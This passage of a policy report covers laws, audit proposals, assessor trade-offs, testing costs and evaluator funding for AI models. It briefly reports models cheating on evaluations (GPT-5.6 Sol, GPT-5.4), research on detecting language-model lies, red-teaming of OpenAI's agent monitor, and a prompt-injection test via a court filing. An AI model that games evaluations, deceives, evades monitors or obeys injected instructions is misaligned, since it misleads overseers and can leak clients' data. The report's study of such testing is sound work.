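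The EU evaluation is the more timely of the two because it comes before release, and it concerns the model itself. But the company reports the results to the AI Office, and only some of them are relevant to a buyer. A bank might want to know how well a model can break into networks, partly because criminals who target it will have the same model, but the evaluation would not show how well the model reviews loan applications.

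### Other laws, bills and pledges

California and New York passed laws on advanced AI before Illinois did. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would set national rules, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

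Politico published Anthropic's competing draft in October 2026. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Instrument | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Annual audit of whether the company follows its framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | Test of the model before release, with two exceptions |
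| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | None required |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked; Anthropic promised to reword part of it | Evaluators would need no license; the government would have to convince a court of imminent catastrophe to block a model |
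| White House accord, September 2026 | A pledge, not a law | Less demanding than "employee-like" access, according to Mowshowitz |

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. The bill may appeal to developers partly because it aims to replace a patchwork of state rules with a single standard. If a federal standard is adopted, Illinois's law lets companies comply by meeting it instead, as long as it is at least about as strict as the state's and includes independent audits.

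None of the House's AI bills had reached a vote of the full chamber by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If a bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Governments as customers

A government can also demand tests as a condition of buying a product. American rules ask agencies to do some testing but don't generally require an independent audit of the vendor. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits, before using it. An agency without access to the model itself can send it queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results, though this second method leaves the vendor in charge of the test. A companion memorandum on purchasing,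 M-25-22, asks agencies to try out products where feasible when they compare bids.

British rules were looser still as of 2025. The government's AI Playbook advises departments to test AI systems, and the Procurement Act 2023 lets them write a test into a tender, but neither requires an outside test for every contract.

A purchasing rule could require evidence about the buyer's own task, which SB 315 and the EU Code can't. For example, a benefits agency could have each bidder's system process the same 1,000 closed cases and have an outside laboratory mark the results. The agency would have that evidence before signing a contract, when bidders have the most reason to cooperate.

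### A proposal modeled on financial audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system that combines the Illinois and EU approaches. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and also judge its systems and practices against laws and the industry's best methods. The proposal covers everyday failures too, such as false medical information and faulty code, so it would be more relevant to buyers than either of those approaches.

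The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Evidence and scope | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, much of it taken on trust; mainly about one system | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word; covers the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
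| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted; covers all relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out that the company deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

The evidence could include a model's internal activity, training records, interviews with staff, minutes of safety decisions and an account of how the company used its computing power. The account of computing power matters most at the top level. A company that hid a model from its auditor would still have needed computing power to train it, and a full account of its chips should show that some of their use was unexplained.

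By these descriptions, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol resembles AAL-1. METR's later work inside Anthropic had some features of AAL-2 but covered one question rather than the whole company. An Illinois audit would cover the whole company, including its internal controls, but might not involve running a model.

Brundage and colleagues borrow several ideas from financial audit, including confidential access to a company's records. They also want an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

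The comparison with financial audits is weaker in two respects. First, a company's accounts for 2025 cover a year that is over, while a model can change within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. They also want automatic monitoring between full audits. Second, Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has no settled equivalent of the rules on what counts as revenue or debt.

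Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and could gain from more demand for it, helped write the paper. That is a reason to look closely at the objections, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but the company still chooses its auditor and can switch to another the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep a well-paying client has a reason to report favorably. The law also leaves "financial interest" undefined, so it is unclear whether a consulting firm like Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, could audit a developer whose models it helps them adopt.

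Financial auditors can lose their licenses or be sued by investors, but the Illinois law doesn't require AI auditors to be licensed or give private citizens a right to sue under it. This difference weakens the argument that investors find financial audits useful despite the same conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

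The state could assign the auditor and charge the developer. Illinois already makes the companies covered by its law share the cost of administering it, so it could collect audit fees the same way. The state would then have to judge which auditors are competent, and officials may have their own reasons to want a favorable or critical report. The doubts about political control of the American testing center would apply here too. But auditors would no longer have to please the developer to keep the work, as they do under the present rule.

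A shortage of qualified auditors may be harder to fix. If a company releases six major models a year and outsiders test each one for the four main EU risks, spending 20 business days on each risk, the testing takes 480 working days, enough to occupy about two teams all year. The think tank interface argued that the Code should require outside assessment by default, because guaranteed demand would encourage new evaluators to enter the market. It also argued that the AI Office should accredit them. Illinois's late start gives firms time to hire. Even so, the first auditors may be large consultancies that know how to check paperwork but not how to find a fault in a test.

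An auditor who arrives a year later also depends on what the company recorded at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects to the FRONTIER Act on these grounds, arguing that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The same objection applies to Illinois law, which requires companies to keep the audit report and the unredacted versions of what they publish, but not the underlying test records. The EU Code acknowledges that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before the company knows the incident has happened. A simple remedy would be to require companies to keep records of every test run, including those they decided not to publish.

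A favorable audit may reassure people more than it should. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. This is better than taking the company's word, but a process can work as intended and still set the danger threshold too high. Illinois also gives companies a reason to promise less or write vaguely, because it penalizes them for breaking their frameworks.

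Publishing the assurance level with each result would help careful readers, but many customers will see only the word "audited" in an advertisement. Illinois bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework, so a developer that advertised a clean audit as proof of safety might be breaking the law. That ban would not cover exaggerated claims about a model's accuracy at legal research.

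## Which assessors can test what, and at what cost

The Illinois and EU checks cover the risk of disasters, so someone else has to find out how well a product does ordinary work. The table rates eight kinds of assessor and gives the basis for each rating. The last column shows whether an assessor can report before most customers have bought the product.

| Assessor | Access | Skill | Money | Independence | Right to publish | In time? |
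|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | High: holds the weights and usage logs | High: Epoch's reruns matched developers' GPQA scores | High: OpenAI gave o3 extra computing power | Low: Meta advertised a rating for an unreleased Llama 4 | High: Thomson Reuters published its own 90% figure | High: o3's score came four months before o3 |
| Rival developer | Medium: OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards for each other | High: both used their in-house tests | High: both train leading models | Low: Cohere competes on the Arena it studied | Medium: OpenAI and Anthropic published by agreement | Low: they tested models already on sale |
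| Government institute | Medium: AISI could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards | High: AISI broke an earlier version in six hours | Medium: CAISI has about $10 million a year | Medium: the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause reports | Medium: CAISI's DeepSeek-R1 results waited for months | Medium: AISI's GPT-6.2 results followed the launch |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Medium: METR could read Sol's written reasoning | High: METR caught Sol cheating | Medium: METR had too few long tasks | Medium: METR contradicted Anthropic, but its staff have friends there | Medium: OpenAI could have blocked parts of the Sol report | Medium: METR tested Sol early, but inconclusively |
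| Commercial testing firm | Low: Artificial Analysis tests paid endpoints | High: Vals had lawyers grade answers blind | Medium: Artificial Analysis can afford to repeat its tests | Medium: Vals tested at least one of its own customers | Medium: vendors could withdraw from Vals's reports | Medium: Vals took three months to publish |
| Academics | Low: Thomson Reuters refused the Stanford team three times | High: the Stanford team registered its queries in advance | Low: hand grading helped limit the study to 202 queries | High: Michigan's team criticized its own hospital's supplier | High: it published results that Epic disputed | Low: it did so three years after Epic's launch |
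| Audit firm | High: Illinois auditors will see unredacted documents | Unproven: AI safety has no settled audit standard | High: Accenture expects to invest $1 billion | Low: Accenture also earns money from AI adoption | Medium: developers can redact Illinois audits | Low: Illinois audits are annual |
| Buyer | Low: LexisNexis's terms barred automated queries | Varies: Mass General Brigham has specialist staff, but small hospitals don't | Low: comparing two legal products takes 235 hours | High: Mass General Brigham's own patients were at stake | Low: some contracts ban publishing test results | High, for itself: Mass General Brigham tested before use |

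Assessors with more access to a system are mostly less independent of the company that sells it. Outsiders usually get deep access through an agreement with the company, which can attach conditions. A university team has little reason to rate a product too favorably, but it can often only send the product questions.

Companies have a real security concern about admitting outsiders. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

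Assessors can also share the work. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues describe four arrangements for developing tests of AI models and propose nine criteria for choosing among them. A government can write the tests itself, write them with a contractor, or fund a third party through grants, and an AI company can write its own.

The American testing institute has tried using a contractor. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement with the institute, then called the USAISI, and argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities. Scale has an interest in making this argument because it sells testing, but the argument is plausible for an agency with $10 million a year. The disadvantage, as for the African teams, is that the institute depends on someone else to repeat a test.

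*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, an essay from May 2026, proposes making third parties responsible for launch scores as well. It describes the weeks before a release as chaotic. A company may plan ten trials of a test, lose three to server faults, and report five because everyone else is ready to launch. An outside laboratory using one standard method would make scores easier to compare.

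A standard method is less suitable for finding the most a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated network attacks when the harness condensed earlier steps to keep the important details available. A laboratory that used a plainer harness would have understated the model's ability. OpenAI suggests its open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as one shared harness for comparing coding agents. That could favor OpenAI's models if they have learned to work with it, so a fair comparison should include at least one harness that OpenAI didn't make.

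### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers have the skill and the money to test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models through the API, with some external filters relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their findings that August.

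Each company reported some results that favored the other's models. Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. Which is better depends on the customer. A law firm might prefer a model that gives fewer wrong answers, as long as it still answers enough questions to be worth paying for.

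Anthropic's praise for o3 is more credible than its praise for Claude would be, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault with a competitor's model. For the same reason, a rival's criticism deserves more caution than its praise. Each company had also developed its tests while working on its own models, so the tests may have suited those models better or worse than they suited the other company's models.

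The exercise mainly tested conduct, so it provides little evidence about which model is more capable. The results also came too late to guide many purchases, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. To test a model before release, a rival would need access to it, which the developer would be very reluctant to give a competitor.

### Trading access for queries or computing power

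Most arguments about outside testing are about how much access assessors should have to a model's inner workings. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked whether an auditor who is refused that access could make up for it with more queries or computing power.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do the auditor's job. They then varied three resources:

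- Access began with the model's answer alone. The next level added the scores or word probabilities behind the answer, and later levels added hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.
- Data was the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges with the model.
- Compute was the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

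Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times, changing the random starting conditions. If a combination with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and few queries, an auditor could trade one resource for the other.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries or exchanges | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
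| Detect whether a developer has passed off the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

The first task is a standard fairness check. If a lender's model gives one group of applicants an average score of 0.60 and another group 0.50, the gap is 0.10. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, increasing the number of queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can calculate the gap from the model's outputs alone. A company that won't reveal its model's internal activity could reasonably offer more queries for this kind of audit.

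In the second task, the developer cheats. For example, when an auditor submits an application that the lender's model would reject, the lender might return the model's answer to a similar application that the model would approve. Nothing about the answer looks wrong, because it did come from the model. When the probe had only the yes-or-no answer, its AUC (the same measure as for Epic's sepsis alarm) stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries.

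Access helped because the intermediate calculations are harder to match to the claimed input than the final answer is. Averaged over all the budgets, seeing the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, bringing the AUC to about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only once the probe could see more than the final answer. An auditor who suspects this kind of cheating therefore can't make up for missing access with more queries.

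For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used recorded exchanges in which a user asked a language model whether a statement was true. Hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Its average AUC was 0.92 with 100 exchanges and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 exchanges and no hidden layers, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. With 3,000 exchanges and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

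How well extra data made up for limited access also depended on the model. For Mistral's model, it could fully make up for the missing layers. Probes given only the text of the replies had an AUC of 0.78 on that model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. A regulator that based auditors' access on a study of Gemma would give them too little for Mistral's model.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. On one new kind, they did no better than chance for two of the models. More data usually made results on new kinds slightly worse, and more access sometimes did, probably because the probes had learned details peculiar to their training examples.

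### Why the trade may not hold for capability tests

These results support asking for access, queries and computing power together instead of arguing over access alone. They don't show how much more of one would make up for less of another when measuring what a commercial model can do.

The classifiers in the first two tasks take five inputs and have three small hidden layers. They can produce a score for a loan application, but they can't write software, use tools or work out that somebody is testing them. The third task used much larger models, but it still involved only judging whether a short reply was a lie.

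The probes also needed labeled training data. For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained them on 1,155 models whose true gaps they had measured. An equivalent probe for capability would need training on models whose true upper limits were already known. METR could not establish that limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, so there would be no reliable label to train on.

"Compute" also means different things in the two settings. In the study, it means the size of the auditor's probe, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters per block. In a capability test, most of the compute goes into letting the model work longer on each task. The study did not vary how long the model worked or include further training of the tested model.

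The study's charts overstate the results even for the tasks they cover, because each point shows the best of 64 runs on the test set. Choosing the best variant inflated scores on Chatbot Arena in much the same way. The averages in the text are less affected. On the other hand, Goyal and colleagues point out that a better-designed auditing method could achieve more with the same resources.

The fairness result still suggests that a buyer who wants to know how often a product makes ordinary mistakes should pay for more questions before asking for deeper access.

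### What a test costs

Testing a chatbot on short questions is cheap. The audits of model hosts, for example, cost less than a dollar each. Testing an agent costs much more because it may work for hours on a single task. OpenAI (2026) cites AISI's simulated network attacks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The models were still improving at the highest budget, so even 100 million tokens were not enough to measure the limit of their performance.

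OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If one attempt costs $20 and the model succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $400 on average. A customer would probably consider the model useless for routine work at that price, though a criminal might consider it cheap.

At the upper end, testing six AI models on a single task could have cost METR up to $60,000. The models had to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from an already fast record. Each could spend up to $10,000, including computing, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If METR had given each model six attempts, as in its time-horizon tests, the total could have reached $360,000.

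The cost of a whole benchmark suite is the number of runs multiplied by the cost of each. A thousand runs cost $5,000 at $5 each and $500,000 at $500 each. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks on many models, received a $600,000 grant for its computing budget in July 2026. The grant listing doesn't include the period covered or the share for benchmarks, so the amount is a better guide to the resources such a group needs than to the price of one suite.

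The other large expense is paying people to write the tasks, build the test environments and read what the models did. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but that the estimate fell to about six after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. Skipping that review would have saved money but roughly doubled the published figure. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

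Skilled people with good access can sometimes learn a lot for much less money. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human work in the training experiment, their labor would cost $36,000. That is less than the maximum cost of giving six models one attempt at the training task, but they could do this work only because OpenAI gave them access.

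### Who pays the evaluators

Donors pay for most of METR's work. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. Its backers include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens" that the companies provide.

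These tokens make METR less than fully independent by the standard that Adan and colleagues applied to free computing credits, but METR could probably buy at least some of the tokens itself with the cash it receives in donations.

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving. Epoch's *Funders* page lists about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, about 96% of the donations for which the page gives an amount. Epoch also does commissioned work for companies whose models it measures. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and it lists the 2026 audit of FrontierMath among its engagements with OpenAI. It holds some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio.

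None of this shows that Epoch has skewed a result, and its finding that two leading models failed to meet its employee standard on any task was unfavorable to those models. But an organization that publishes on the pace of AI would be easier to trust if it did not own AI stocks. Its full disclosure helps because readers know where to look for bias.

Evaluators have different rules on donations from employees of leading AI companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, accepts them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. METR refuses them. Brundage presents the donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability, which may be true, but METR's rule is easier for an outsider to check. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5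 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14.

Evaluators have started to write common rules. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent organizations working in the public interest. Speakers at its launch in San Diego came from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND, among others. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, published on December 4, 2025, sets conditions for independence, access and transparency. It makes sense to combine the three, because an evaluator who takes no money from a company still depends on it if the company decides what the evaluator may see and publish.

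*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating the evaluators who work inside a company, because people who return to the same company for years may grow too comfortable with it. However, each new evaluator needs time to learn the company's systems. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the assessment.

Donations may not be enough to test every important model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would help start. Evaluators would then depend on the whole industry instead of one client, which could still be a problem if the industry's association helped choose who got the money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification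 Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. It is right to separate them, because an independent panel could choose the evaluators no matter who collected the money.

Investors could also create some demand for audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) suggests that AI companies that sell shares to the public without hiring auditors could face lawsuits if a model's failure later lowers the share price. The threat of lawsuits would encourage audits of risks large enough to affect the share price, but would do little to help a hospital compare two alarms.

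### Five checks before a large purchase

Buyers can still do a lot before these institutions mature. According to AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision a result could change. Buyers usually have to decide which product to choose, whether to buy one at all, and when to stop using it.

Suppose a law firm has $100,000 to spend on checks before it buys an AI research assistant for 400 lawyers. A lawyer's time costs the firm $150 an hour and checking an answer takes 15 minutes, so each checked answer costs $37.50. The budget below excludes subscriptions.

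| Check | What the money buys | Cost | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test shared with nine other firms | 440 questions to each of six products; the firm pays a tenth | $9,900 | Products that are clearly worse than the rest | Problems with the firm's own specialties |
| Contract conditions | 20 hours of negotiation | $3,000 | Unannounced changes after purchase | Anything that nobody goes on to test |
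| Blind trial of the two best products | 470 of the firm's own questions to each | $35,250 | A difference of about five points on the firm's work | Rare errors and later changes |
| Commissioned independent test | Six weeks of a specialist's time | $36,000 | Leaks of client files, deliberate attacks, a substituted model | How the firm's lawyers will use the product |
| Staged rollout | Checks on 400 answers given to the first 20 users | $15,000 | Careless reliance and poor fit with daily work | Serious errors rarer than about 1 in 130 |
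| Total | | $99,150 | | |

Firms get the best value by sharing a test. If the firm spent $10,000 alone, it could put 133 questions to each of two products and would reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. If ten firms each contributed $10,000, they could compare six products almost as precisely as in the $35,250 trial, though the questions would fit each firm less well. Buyers with similar work can also share their findings. Schwartz and Waters (2026) observe that studies of AI in real use tend to be detailed but small and disconnected. A common set of questions would partly solve that problem.

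The firms should keep the questions secret and query the products through their own accounts, so that no vendor can tune its model to the test or withdraw after a bad result. An open benchmark doesn't offer this protection. Artificial Lawyer's *AgentEval Launches Open-Source AI Benchmarking Initiative* (2025) describes a project that promised to help law firms compare products and help vendors improve their models on the same benchmark. Those aims conflict once vendors train on the questions. Firms can still use public material to save design work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for organizations building their own tests. NIST's *AITE FAQ* describes a program that tests any model meeting its rules and publishes the results, but a vendor has to submit its model first.

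Contract conditions are easiest to get while several vendors are still competing for the sale. Open Contracting Partnership's *Evaluation tips*, written for public buyers, recommends getting the vendor to commit to openness about changes and including a way to return to an earlier version. The buyer should also ask for a version number with every answer, permission to run automated tests, and the right to bring in an outside evaluator and publish the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that the parties may not foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need, so the contract should say how to request more. But many vendors rent their models from a developer and can't promise access they don't have.

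For the blind trial, an assistant removes the product names from the answers, mixes them with some that the firm's own lawyers wrote, and gives them to graders in random order. The trial includes the lawyers' answers because both products could be worse than the firm's present way of working. Ten lawyers could finish the grading in about three full days each, which leaves little time for the products to change during the trial.

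A specialist looks for failures that an ordinary sample of questions would probably miss. For example, the specialist could hide an instruction in a court filing and see whether the assistant obeys it and reveals another client's documents. Because the firm pays for the test, the vendor can't withdraw. But unless the contract allows publication, other buyers won't learn the result and may pay for the same test.

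The rollout comes last because it exposes real clients to errors. It is also the only one of the five checks that shows what lawyers do with the answers, such as whether they stop opening the cited cases after a few good weeks. If the firm finds no serious errors in 400 checked answers, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.75%. The firm should decide beforehand how many errors would end the rollout, which Utah did not do for its prescribing pilot.

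The order lets the firm stop after spending $48,150 if the blind trial shows that neither product is better than the firm's lawyers working as they do now.
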